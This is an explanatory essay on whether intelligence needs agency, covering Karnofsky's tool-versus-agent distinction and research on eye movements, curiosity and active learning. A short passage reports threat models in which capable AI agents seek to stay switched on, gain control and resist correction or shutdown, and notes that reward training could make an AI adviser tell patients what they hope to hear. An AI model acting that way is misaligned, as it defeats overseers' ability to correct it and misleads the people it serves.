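# Choosing what to observe, learn and think about: can intelligence be separated from agency?

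## What the question is and the terms it uses

Animals and people choose much of the information that reaches them. Both move their eyes, and people also pick what to read and whom to ask. Psychologists and neuroscientists study this selection as attention, curiosity or exploration; statisticians and computer scientists study it as the design of experiments and as active learning. This selection also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers hope to build a machine that understands the world at least as well as people do but has no goals for how the world should go. Critics reply that a mind can't understand much without choosing what to look at and think about, and that a machine that makes such choices is already an agent.

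### One medical question, four levels of selection

A sixty-year-old woman has a torn cartilage in her knee. Her doctor has offered an operation, and she wants to know whether it would help her more than exercises. She finds a review article, skips the methods and looks at the paragraph about people over fifty. She reads that there was no difference after two years, then rereads the sentence because she cannot tell at first whether the operation failed or both groups got better. The article leaves out patients whose knee locks, as hers does, so she picks a second article that covers them. That article doesn't settle the question either, so she decides which doctor to ask, the surgeon who operates on such knees every week or a rheumatologist who would earn nothing from the operation.

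Her glance is selection in sensing, because sharp vision covers only a small patch around the point where her eyes rest, and she has to direct it somewhere. Rereading the sentence is selection in thinking, because the page holds nothing new and she is putting effort into one puzzle instead of another. With the second article she selects what to study, and with the doctor she selects whom to consult. From the glance to the doctor, these choices tend to take more time and effort and have wider effects. A glance takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the world, whereas an appointment uses someone else's time, and a doctor, unlike a page, may shape the answer to influence what she does next.

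She chooses each observation based on what she learned from the earlier ones, which is called *active sampling*. *Attention* is the selection of some of the available information for further processing, as when she focuses on one paragraph of a full page. If her daughter had printed a folder of articles and she had read it from front to back, she would have been a *passive learner* with respect to the folder, meaning a learner that doesn't choose which data it receives. It is hard for a person to be completely passive, since even then she would have chosen where to look on each page.

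Gottlieb, Oudeyer and colleagues (2013) observe in *Information seeking, curiosity and attention* that intelligent animals devote much time and energy to obtaining information. According to Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2018), researchers have mostly chosen the stimuli and tasks for people in laboratory studies, and the mechanisms of active sampling remain poorly understood. They distinguish information sampling, which reduces uncertainty relevant to a familiar task, from information search, an open-ended investigation that may turn up new tasks. The woman with the bad knee is sampling. She would be searching if she had begun to wonder why some people's joints never wear out and read on with no decision to make.

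### Agents, cognition and two kinds of goal

Here, an *agent* is a system that selects its actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. The woman is an agent because she books the rheumatologist expecting a franker answer. A thermostat is not, since it switches on the boiler when the temperature drops without any expectation about the room. Philosophers often require more, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) describes their interest in intention and in whether an agent's mental states cause its acts. AI researchers generally use looser conditions than those applied to people, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also notes.

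*Cognition* means forming, updating and using beliefs or predictions, and it includes perception, learning and reasoning. The definition leaves out action because, if every step of thought counted as an action, the definition alone would rule out thinking without acting.

Agency comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat it as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example doesn't quite fit, because people with the classic form of the syndrome can still blink and move their eyes up and down, which gives them some choice over what they see. They can also choose what to think about.

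*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its favouring some outcomes over others. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count a chess engine as goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. They do not count a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) if its training rewards only the probability it gave to the true class, but they do if its designers gave one class double weight.

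The choice of training score can slant a system that would otherwise only report frequencies. Suppose that a fraction *p* of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour, and that a program gives the probability of a tumour as *q*. If its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, its average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. If one in ten of these scans shows a tumour, the best answer is 10%. Doubling the weight on tumour cases raises the best answer to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or about 18%, so the program now leans towards reporting a tumour even though the evidence is the same. This is a very limited sort of preference, because it doesn't concern what happens to the patient.

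An *epistemic goal* is a goal about the system's own state of knowledge, and a *world goal* is a goal about how things outside the system turn out. The woman's epistemic goal is to be less unsure about the operation, and her world goal is to walk without pain. People's epistemic goals usually serve their world goals, as hers does, but someone who reads about the history of surgery for pleasure may have an epistemic goal that has little to do with any world goal.

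Cognitive scientists have drawn a similar distinction between actions. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) found that players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together, moved and rotated pieces in ways best understood as aids to their own thinking. Players could rotate a piece more quickly and reliably on the screen than in their heads. In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003) define epistemic actions as physical actions that simplify internal problem solving, as opposed to moving a person closer to an external goal. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that something must be wrong with the distinction. The objection is strong if the labels are meant for bodily movements, since one turn of a Tetris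 piece can both show the player where it fits and bring it nearer to fitting. It is weaker against a distinction between goals, because a single action can serve two goals at once.

A system that chose its observations only to learn more would meet the definition of an agent but have no world goal. Whether a system is an agent is therefore a separate question from whether it has goals for the world, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from answering one question with arguments about the other.

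### How machines learn from prediction and from reward

A machine-learning model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which together determine its output for a given input. *Training* means adjusting those numbers, a little at a time, so that the outputs score better on some measure.

For a language model, the first measure is prediction. The developer's software gives it the words "the surgeon repaired the torn", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the original text continued with "cartilage", the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "cartilage" slightly more probable there, then moves on to another passage. After an enormous amount of text, the model has learned much about the subjects it covers, because knowing about knees helps to predict sentences about knees. In the plain version of this procedure, the model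 is a passive learner, meaning that it has no influence over which passage comes next.

A system can predict whether a statement is true or which words will come next. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05, the probability that the statement is true. A language model predicts the next words, so it can give a very high probability to a falsehood that people repeat often enough. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* explains that a model that learns to imitate its training text can pick up goal-directed patterns along with the facts, because many of the people who wrote that text were pursuing goals.

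*Reinforcement learning* means training a system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is called a reward, and training usually aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This differs from learning to predict a fixed text in two ways. First, a reward can depend on what the output brings about, whereas the text already contained the right next word before the model produced anything. Second, the system's actions help determine what it observes next, so it is no longer a passive learner. If a medical adviser were rewarded whenever a patient left satisfied, training could teach it to give sound advice or, equally well, to say what patients hoped to hear.

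### Three claims that are easy to run together

With these terms in place, the argument that intelligence needs agency comes apart into three claims:

- Natural intelligences select information in pursuit of goals.
- A system unable to select its information would be less capable than one that could.
- A system able to select its information must be an agent.

The claim about natural intelligences is empirical and broadly right, but they sometimes select an observation without having a goal in view. The mechanisms that Gottlieb and colleagues review include automatic biases towards novelty and surprise as well as systematic search. For example, people turn their heads automatically at a loud bang.

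The claim that a learner without choice is "less capable" could mean that it needs more data to reach the same performance, that it needs more time, or that it never gets there. Only the last of these would limit what a passive learner could understand. A difference in performance also wouldn't show that the learner has to select the data itself, because a model may gain a great deal from data chosen well by a person or a separate program.

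Both of these claims could be true while the claim about agency is false. For example, a nurse might use a printed chart to diagnose knee pain. The nurse starts at the top box, asks whether the knee locks, and follows the arrow for yes or no to the next question. Because each question depends on the answers so far, the nurse reaches a likely diagnosis with fewer questions than a form listing all of them would take. Selecting the questions improves the procedure, even though the chart is a sheet of paper and has no expectations about anything.

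Someone who thinks selection requires agency can fairly reply that the doctors who drew the chart are agents and did the selecting, and that the chart is of no use with a patient they did not foresee. The narrower claim worth arguing about is that a system which selects *well in situations nobody foresaw* must work out for itself what each possible observation would bring, and choose accordingly. That does look like selecting actions for their expected outcomes. But those outcomes might all be changes in the system's own uncertainty, and it takes a further argument to show that the system must also have goals for the world. The behavior of people and animals cannot supply that argument, because they evolved hunger and fear along with curiosity and never show one without the others. As Bengio and colleagues point out, AI developers have modeled their systems on human cognition and so have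 pursued intelligence and agency together.

### Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent

The best-known attempt to separate intelligence from agency is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, written in 2012 by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute took for granted that a highly intelligent machine would be an agent.

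His example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. He conceded that one could fit a mathematical function to the software's behaviour and say that it maximises that function. But he said that one can do this with any set of actions, and that no such quantity drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

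Karnofsky then described a tool and an agent as two-step procedures that share the same first step, in which the program calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions score well. An agent instead carries out A. Where programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose either second step, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this. He expected the same of highly intelligent machines, but said he was not highly confident of it. *Tool AI* has since become the usual name for a system that computes and displays answers and leaves all action to people.

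The words "existing data set D" matter most for the selection of information. Critics had already told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes D as given. It might have a small, safe set of ways to fetch more data, fixed in advance, and if more data would help, it can display what it suggests collecting and why. People could drop parts of their review of these suggestions, field by field, once experience showed that the process worked.

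This answer works well for some of the choices in the knee case. A tool could tell the woman which article to read next or which doctor to see, and she could decide whether to do it. It works much less well for thinking, because a program may make an enormous number of choices about which lines of reasoning to continue or drop, and nobody could approve them one at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) had raised this point in *Dreams of friendliness*, where he wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted the passage and found it vague, with some reason, since it does not say whether these are epistemic goals or world goals. The writer Gwern later developed the objection much more fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

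Newer systems also fit the two-step description less well than Google Maps does. A neural network can propose a chess move immediately, with any planning it does implicit in its learned numbers. A programmer can still display the move and leave a person to play it, so advising can still be separated from acting. But there may be no readable account of the calculation, and Karnofsky's argument that tools are safer relied partly on having one.

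The question matters because many of the gravest worries about advanced AI concern agents with goals for the world. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, knows more about its surroundings and controls more of them. Bengio and colleagues expect capable agents to acquire these intermediate aims whatever their original goal, and to come into conflict with people who try to correct them or shut them down. A system with no goals for the world would have no motive to pursue these aims or resist correction. People could still use it to do harm. A user could also make it part of an agent, but would have to add the missing step by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer and reporting the result.

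If capability requires the dangerous kind of agency, a safe tool cannot be as capable as an agent. Developers would have to choose between a weaker system and a riskier one, and competing companies or states would be under pressure to take the risk. If capability does not require it, developers could have the understanding without the danger. That is the hope behind the non-agentic predictor whose formal safety case appeared with LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The answer could also fall between these two cases. A tool that lagged an agent by a few per cent might still be worth choosing, but probably few people would choose one that lagged by a factor of a thousand.

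## How animals and people choose what to sense

Vision is the best sense for studying how far animals and people select information to serve their goals, because an eye tracker can record where a person is looking up to a thousand times a second. Researchers can then compare each glance with the one that would have helped the person most.

### Why eyes have to move

People see sharply only in a patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, using the fovea, a pit near the centre of the retina. With the rest of the retina, they can detect a shape or a movement but usually can't read a printed word. The eye therefore rests on one point for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*), then jumps to another (a *saccade*). *Searchers adjust their eye-movement dynamics to target characteristics in natural scenes* reports that people searching a complex scene make three to four saccades a second. At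 three a second, someone awake for sixteen hours would make about 170,000, too many to deliberate over each one.

Animals without a fovea, such as rats and mice, choose what to sense in other ways. Rats and mice sweep their whiskers across objects to locate them and sniff to sample smells, as *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task* describes.

### How the task changes where people look

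The classic evidence that goals affect where people look comes from the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose *Eye Movements and Vision* appeared in English in 1967. He recorded one person's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting of a man who returns unexpectedly to his family from exile. The person viewed the painting seven times, for three minutes each, with a different instruction each time. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* recounts that the viewer looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when asked how wealthy the family was, and at the people's faces when asked their ages.

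One viewer is weak evidence, but Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people. They could look at the painting for as long as they liked. When asked how long the visitor had been away, they spent over half their viewing time on him. The researchers then gave a statistical classifier only the proportions of time that a viewer had spent on seven regions of the painting. It correctly identified which of seven tasks the viewer had been given 51.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

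Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting might explain some of the differences. But it can't explain the main pattern, which is that people almost ignored the furniture when estimating ages, went back to it when working out what the family had been doing, and ignored it again when memorising clothes.

*The Changing Landscape* describes a replication by Castelhano and colleagues in which the task changed where people looked but not how long each fixation lasted. These experiments add up glances over a whole viewing, so they don't show whether any single glance was a good choice.

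### What an ideal searcher would do

To judge single glances, researchers need a standard of what the best glance would have been. Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, worked one out for finding a faint striped patch in a field of visual noise. They first measured how well a person could detect the patch at 25 places while staring at the centre of the screen. They then gave a simulated searcher the same uneven eyesight. It works as follows:

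1. It starts with a probability for each place where the target could be.
2. It takes a noisy reading from every place at once and updates all the probabilities, giving more weight to readings from places where the target would have been easy to see.
3. If the probability of one place passes a set threshold, it names that place and stops.
4. Otherwise it considers every point where the eye could go next and works out how likely it would be to name the right place after looking there. It moves the eye to the best point and returns to step 2.

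In step 2, the probability that the target is at place *i* is proportional to the starting probability of that place multiplied by exp(Σ *d*²*W*), where the sum runs over all fixations so far. For each fixation, *W* is the reading from place *i*, and *d* is how visible the target would have been there from where the eye was pointing. In step 4, the score of a point *k* is Σ *p*(*i*) × *P*(correct | *i*, *k*), which is the chance of a correct answer after looking at *k*, averaged over the places where the target might be.

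The best place to look is sometimes different from the target's most likely location. Suppose the target has a 40% chance of being at A and a 30% chance each of being at B and C, which are so close together that one look between them shows both perfectly. A searcher that looks at A will see the target 40% of the time and otherwise have to guess between B and C, so its chance of being right is 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. If it looks between B and C instead, it will either see the target or know by elimination that the target is at A, so it is certain to be right. The ideal searcher sometimes looks at a point between several candidates, and sometimes makes a long jump to an unlikely region just to rule it out.

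Najemnik and Geisler compared this searcher with two people looking for the patch at one of 85 places, under twelve combinations of noise and visibility. The people needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They far outperformed a searcher that chose its fixations at random but was otherwise ideal, even when that searcher never looked at the same place twice. The two people were apparently Najemnik and Geisler, judging by their initials, but a third person, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, performed similarly.

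People find targets surprisingly well, given how poorly they combine information from one fixation to the next. Najemnik and Geisler found that this weakness matters little. In their simulations, the estimated probability that the target was at its true location rose steeply only in the last fixation or two, so a perfect memory of earlier fixations would have added almost nothing to a rough memory of where the eyes had already been.

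A near-ideal number of fixations doesn't prove that people calculate the ideal place to look. A simpler searcher that always looked where the target was most likely to be needed only 0.5 to 2 more fixations than the ideal searcher. Najemnik and Geisler thought it a poor model of people because its fixations didn't form a ring around the centre of the display, as those of people and the ideal searcher did. Clarke and colleagues later matched human performance with a model that had no map of probabilities. It drew each eye movement at random from the movements people tend to make, so it shared useful human habits such as looking at the centre more than the edges.

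### Searches in which people look in the wrong place

Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt (2017), in *Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal*, designed a search task to tell good choices from good habits. People had to say whether a grid of short lines contained one tilted 45 degrees to the right. On one half of the screen, the other lines all leaned roughly the same way, so people could spot the target even from the corner of their eye. On the other half, the angles varied so much that people had to look directly at the lines. In a pilot test, people who kept their gaze at the centre detected 96% of targets among the similar lines but only 61% among the varied ones, not much better than guessing. The best strategy was therefore to look only at the half with varied lines.

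Only one of the fourteen people in the main experiment came close to doing that. On average, the group sent about half of their early glances to the easy half, and each of these added about 360 milliseconds to the search when there was no target. They might have been double-checking, so the researchers ran a second experiment with fourteen more people and included some displays that were entirely easy or entirely hard. People did double-check, making about seven unnecessary eye movements on an easy display before deciding that it held no target. But they also took 21% longer on the split displays than the average of their own times on the two uniform kinds. Double-checking alone would not have produced that difference, so they must also have been dividing their glances badly between the halves.

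People have failed in similar ways with other displays. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, used three objects and varied their spacing or size so that the best strategy changed abruptly at a critical value, but none of their observers changed strategy.

People may search inefficiently because efficient eye movements take too long to plan. In *Efficient saccade planning requires time* (2025), conditions with more efficient saccades also had longer delays before the eye moved. It could then be sensible to look quickly at a less useful place. This explanation doesn't fit the line search very well, because the people who looked at the easy half most were also the slowest to find the target. Lack of effort is not a good explanation either, since neither money for faster answers nor tight deadlines improved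 the inefficient searchers' performance.

The kind of display mattered a great deal. In *Variable search for orientation, uniformly optimal search for identity*, Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues had thirty people do the line search and also look for an icon on a mock computer desktop, with identical folders on one half and assorted icons on the other. The best strategy was the same in both tasks. Participants searched the lines as variably and wastefully as earlier groups had, but with the icons they directed nearly all their glances to the half where they were needed. Follow-up experiments showed that colour and familiarity did not explain the difference. People seem to search close to the ideal or far from it depending on what they are looking for, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

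Searching well may also take less calculation than the ideal searcher does. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, studied searches too brief for eye movements and found that simple, fixed rules came close to the best possible performance. Radulescu, van Opheusden and colleagues (2026), in *A Resource-Rational Account of Human Eye Movements During Immersive Visual Search*, had people look for objects in virtual rooms and used reinforcement learning to train programs on the same task, with a small penalty for each look. The programs learned to always look at the object most likely to be the target. This partly matched where people looked, though the match depended heavily on which object features the researchers gave the programs.

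### Choosing where to look to answer a question

Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016), in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, studied a task in which no single place holds the whole answer, unlike in a search. Judging from a picture how long a visitor has been away is another such task. Participants had to say whether a hidden pattern was patchy or striped, and the stripes could run horizontally or vertically. A black mask covered the image, and a small spot of the pattern appeared wherever the participant looked. Participants had to answer after an unpredictable number of looks.

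The researchers wrote a program that calculated, after each look, which spot could be expected to reveal the most about the category. They compared the efficiency of different strategies by counting how many looks each needed to gain the same information. Participants were 2.93 times as efficient as a strategy of uncovering random spots. They were 1.8 to 1.9 times as efficient as simulated strategies that copied some of the participants' general habits but ignored the details of what each look had revealed, so those habits alone didn't explain the participants' choices.

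The program did better still, by a factor of 2.48, when it had sharper vision than the participants, accurate expectations about the patterns and perfect aim. Its advantage fell to a factor of 1.45 when it had the participants' noisy vision, mistaken expectations and inaccurate eye movements. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate that people's choice of where to look was about 70% efficient (1 divided by 1.45).

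The researchers also tested a program that looked wherever it was most uncertain about the colour. Its choices were negatively correlated with where people looked. The participants seem to have been looking for whatever would answer the question, rather than at whatever they knew least about. They moved their eyes about every 400 milliseconds, with no sign of deliberation, and were nearly as efficient on the first day as on the last. This is good evidence that an epistemic goal can guide choices too quick for conscious thought. But there were only three participants, the experimenters supplied the question, and looking through a peephole is unusual.

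### Whether seeing requires moving

People who cannot move their eyes provide a natural test of how much vision depends on choosing where to look. *Saccades without eye movements* (Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay, 1997) describes a young woman whose eyes had been immobile since birth but who saw surprisingly well. When she read or looked at pictures, she moved her head in quick jumps with pauses between them, much as other people move their eyes. She developed this pattern with different muscles, which suggests that it is a very useful way to sample a scene. Since she always chose where to look, her case can't show whether she could have learned to see without doing so.

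*Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) reports the best-known animal experiment on how an animal's own movement affects its visual development. The experimenters raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for daily sessions in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements turned a beam that carried the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens later put out a paw when the experimenters lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with an apparent drop beneath one side. The carried kittens did neither, but they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

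The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one it is often cited for, that perception requires action. The carried kittens could still move their eyes, so they were not completely passive, but they had no control over where their bodies went. They may also have seen depth without learning to act on it, since the tests measured what they did with their paws and where they walked.

The passive kittens may also have stopped paying attention to scenery that moved whatever they did. Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988) tested this in *Attention and the depth perception of kittens*. They found that kittens unable to walk about could also learn to avoid the deep side if they had moving objects to watch. On this account, walking had mattered because it kept the kittens attentive. This weakens the case that a learner has to move itself around, but it doesn't show that a learner can manage without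 selection, because attention is itself a form of selection.

### Moving for information and moving for a task

Some animals have to move their whole bodies to find out what they need to know. A bacterium can find food by swimming towards higher concentrations of a chemical, but a moth far downwind of a mate cannot search this way, because turbulence breaks the scent into whiffs with long gaps between them. Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007) proposed a rule for such searches in *"Infotaxis" as a strategy for searching without gradients*. The searcher keeps a map of probabilities for where the source might be. A whiff makes some places more likely, and a long gap makes others less likely, because a source there should have produced a whiff by now. At each step, the searcher makes the move that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the source the most. Reaching the source removes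 all the uncertainty, so the rule also gets the searcher there.

This loop is much the same as the ideal searcher's, except that it moves a body instead of an eye. In simulations, it produced zigzags and wide sideways sweeps like those of flying moths. The resemblance is suggestive, but a moth could fly in much the same way without a map, by surging upwind when it smells something and sweeping from side to side when it loses the scent.

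A movement that gathers information may not come from a goal of gathering it. Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, using the glass knifefish, which finds its way in the dark with a weak electric field and tries to stay inside a moving shelter. Its receptors, like many biological sensors, respond to change and stop responding to whatever stays constant. In a simple model, the response is *y* = γ*v*, where *v* is the fish's velocity and γ is how steeply the signal changes with position. If the fish keeps still, the response is zero wherever the fish is. It would therefore lose track of its position if it tried to hold still. No control system relying on this sensor alone could hold the fish at a fixed point, so it has to keep moving to and fro. Lamperski and colleagues derived this movement from the task of staying near a position,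 without giving the fish any reward for information.

They claim only that explanations in terms of information are incomplete, not that they are wrong. They also report that animals from amoebae to humans alternate between fast movements that increase sensory feedback and slower ones that serve the task directly. They suggest that rising uncertainty may trigger the switch, in which case the animal would be responding to uncertainty without aiming to reduce it for its own sake. Someone watching a fish wriggle in its shelter therefore can't tell from the movement alone whether the fish has an epistemic goal, a world goal or both.

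### Attention that no current goal directs

People sometimes look at things that don't help with their task. In *Our eyes do not always go where we want them to go*, Theeuwes and colleagues (1998) asked people to look at the one circle of a different colour. When an irrelevant new circle suddenly appeared elsewhere, their eyes often went to it first. Researchers still dispute how automatic this is. In *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992) found that a sudden flash drew the attention of people who were looking for something sudden, but not of people who were looking for a colour. If they are right, a person's goal helps to determine what distracts them, even when they would prefer not to be distracted.

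Past experience also steers attention. A colour that once earned people money can keep distracting them after the payments stop and the colour no longer matters. Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2012), in *Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control*, argued from such findings that the usual division between goals and eye-catching stimuli leaves out a person's history of selection and reward. A reward-trained habit may draw attention away from the current goal, as a loud noise does. Eye movements also have biases, including one towards the middle of a picture, which *Scanpath modeling and classification with hidden Markov models* attributes to the system that moves the eyes. During each fixation, the eyes also drift and make tiny, largely involuntary jumps.

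An animal that turns towards a bang is acting by reflex and has not chosen to turn based on what it expects to see. The reflex helped its ancestors to survive, which would explain why the animal has it, but that does not make the turn goal-directed.

How much of sensory selection is guided by goals varies too much with the task to be given as a single percentage. About half of people's early glances were useless when they searched the split display of lines, but very few were when they searched for icons. Efficiency also doesn't measure goal-directedness directly, because a useless glance can be a badly chosen attempt to be sure, and a useful one can come from habit. The evidence supports the claim that when people have a task, it largely determines which parts of a scene they look at over several seconds or more, though reflex and habit produce many of the individual glances.

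## How people choose what to study, read and whom to ask

A bad choice of course or adviser can waste months, while a badly chosen glance wastes a fraction of a second and the next one can make up for it. People also have to choose courses and advisers before they know what they can learn from them. Psychologists mostly study such choices with small learning problems in which they can record every decision, such as which puzzle an adult practises or which of two strangers a child believes.

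### What curiosity tracks

Psychologists have three main proposals about what makes someone curious about one thing rather than another. The first is *novelty*, or how little of it the person has seen before. The second is *uncertainty*, or how badly the person can predict it. The third is *learning progress*, or how fast the person's predictions of it are improving.

A new subject often scores highly on novelty, uncertainty and learning progress, but the three can lead to different choices. Suppose a man with a free hour can look through a box of old postcards, guess the results of coin tosses, or practise telling two warblers apart by their songs. He has never seen the postcards, but they all show beaches and he could describe most of them in advance. Each coin toss leaves him with one bit of uncertainty, the most that a question with two answers can have. He has improved from 60% to 75%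 correct with the warblers, which leaves about 0.81 bits. He should choose the postcards for novelty, the coin for uncertainty and the warblers for learning progress.

A person who seeks only uncertainty may keep watching things they can't learn to predict, such as the tosses of a fair coin. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random ones, like the pattern of raindrops. A better rule would count only the uncertainty that more observation could remove. But someone following that rule has to estimate in advance how much there is to learn.

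A learner can track learning progress without such a forecast, by noticing whether its recent guesses have been getting better. *The Curious U* describes learning progress, which researchers first proposed for artificial agents, as a computationally simple approximation to the ideal rule, and notes that they have not agreed on a formula for it. The formula matters when something changes and a learner's guesses suddenly get worse. If only improvement counts, the learner will turn away when there is something new to find out. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, therefore propose counting both improvement and decline.

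### What infants look at and test

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 7- and 8-month-olds animations in which a patterned screen rose and fell, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers calculated the probability *p* of each event from counts of the events before it. They defined an event's complexity as −log₂ *p*, so less probable events were more complex. Infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits (a probability of about 42%), and more likely to look away when events were more predictable or more surprising.

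The effect was small and only just statistically significant. Each unit of squared distance from the average complexity, measured in standard deviations, raised the chance of looking away by 5%. A second experiment with three boxes produced a larger effect, of 31% or 43% depending on the version of the program. These results fit the learning-progress explanation, because infants can learn little from events that are fully predictable or random. They also fit a simpler explanation that Kidd and colleagues mention, which is that rare events take more effort to store in memory and infants avoid that effort.

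In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) studied 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw an object do something impossible, such as a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, while others saw nearly the same scene with an ordinary ending. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned more about the object and explored it more. The American broadcaster PBS reported Stahl's estimate that about 70% of those who saw the ball pass through the wall investigated it further. They tended to bang the ball on the tray, whereas infants who had seen a toy car float in mid-air tended to drop the car.

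Novelty alone can't explain this, because Perez and Feigenson (2022) recount that infants who had seen the ball pass through the wall mostly explored that ball, even though they could have played with a new toy. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events only because of how the events look. Appearance explains less well why infants banged the ball and dropped the car, since these actions resemble tests of whether the ball is solid and whether the car can float. But an infant might bang a ball only because the wall had drawn attention to collisions, so it isn't certain that the infant had a question in mind.

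### Adults who could practise whatever they liked

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, had 382 adults play a guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The second family also varied in an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random, but the instructions said only that a monster's appearance might predict what it ate. Everyone played each family 15 times, then chose which family to play on each of 250 more turns. The payment was a flat one dollar.

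The researchers asked roughly half of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other players spent 23% of their turns on it and 33% on the easiest family. The players expecting a test therefore spent more turns on a family they could not learn, but they also learned more. Of these 196 players, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 others.

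Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices by giving each family a score of *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*P*, where *C* is how many of the last 15 guesses were correct and *P* is how much the player improved between the earlier and later part of those guesses. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how much the player cared about each. For more than 70% of players, a formula with both terms predicted choices better than one with only a single term. Among players whose choices mainly followed their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty.

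This is good evidence that many adults notice their own progress, but weaker evidence that noticing it made them learn more. Someone who was good at the third family would have improved at it and stayed with it, and so would have looked guided by progress. The average weight on progress was also small in both groups. Poli, Meyer and colleagues used a different task in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. They found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were learning more from it, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. The three proposals are probably compatible, since people seem to use several of these signals at once.

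### Whether choosing helps people learn

People who choose their own examples might learn more because the examples are better or because choosing makes them think harder. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a *yoked design*, in which one person chooses the examples and another receives the same ones in the same order. If only the quality of the examples matters, both learners should do equally well, and both should do better than someone who receives random examples. The experiment with the walking and carried kittens also used a yoked design.

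In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues used a problem simple enough that people's performance could be compared with a mathematical standard. They showed 33 students pictures of alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth eggs usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which snakes gave way to birds. One group chose which 45 eggs to hatch in each session, and another group saw random eggs. When the hatchings were reliable, the students who chose their eggs made better guesses throughout. When 40% of the hatchings were misleading, choosing made no visible difference.

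Even with reliable hatchings, people gained much less than they could have. The choosers' average error shrank by about 3% with each egg, whereas a good algorithm can guarantee about 29%. Eyesight may explain part of the gap, because people could only just distinguish shapes that differed by 6% of the range. Someone who always hatched the egg in the middle of the remaining range would reach that limit after four eggs, so the other 41 could add little. When 40% of hatchings were misleading, people's errors shrank by about 0.5% per egg, the same rate that the algorithm guarantees.

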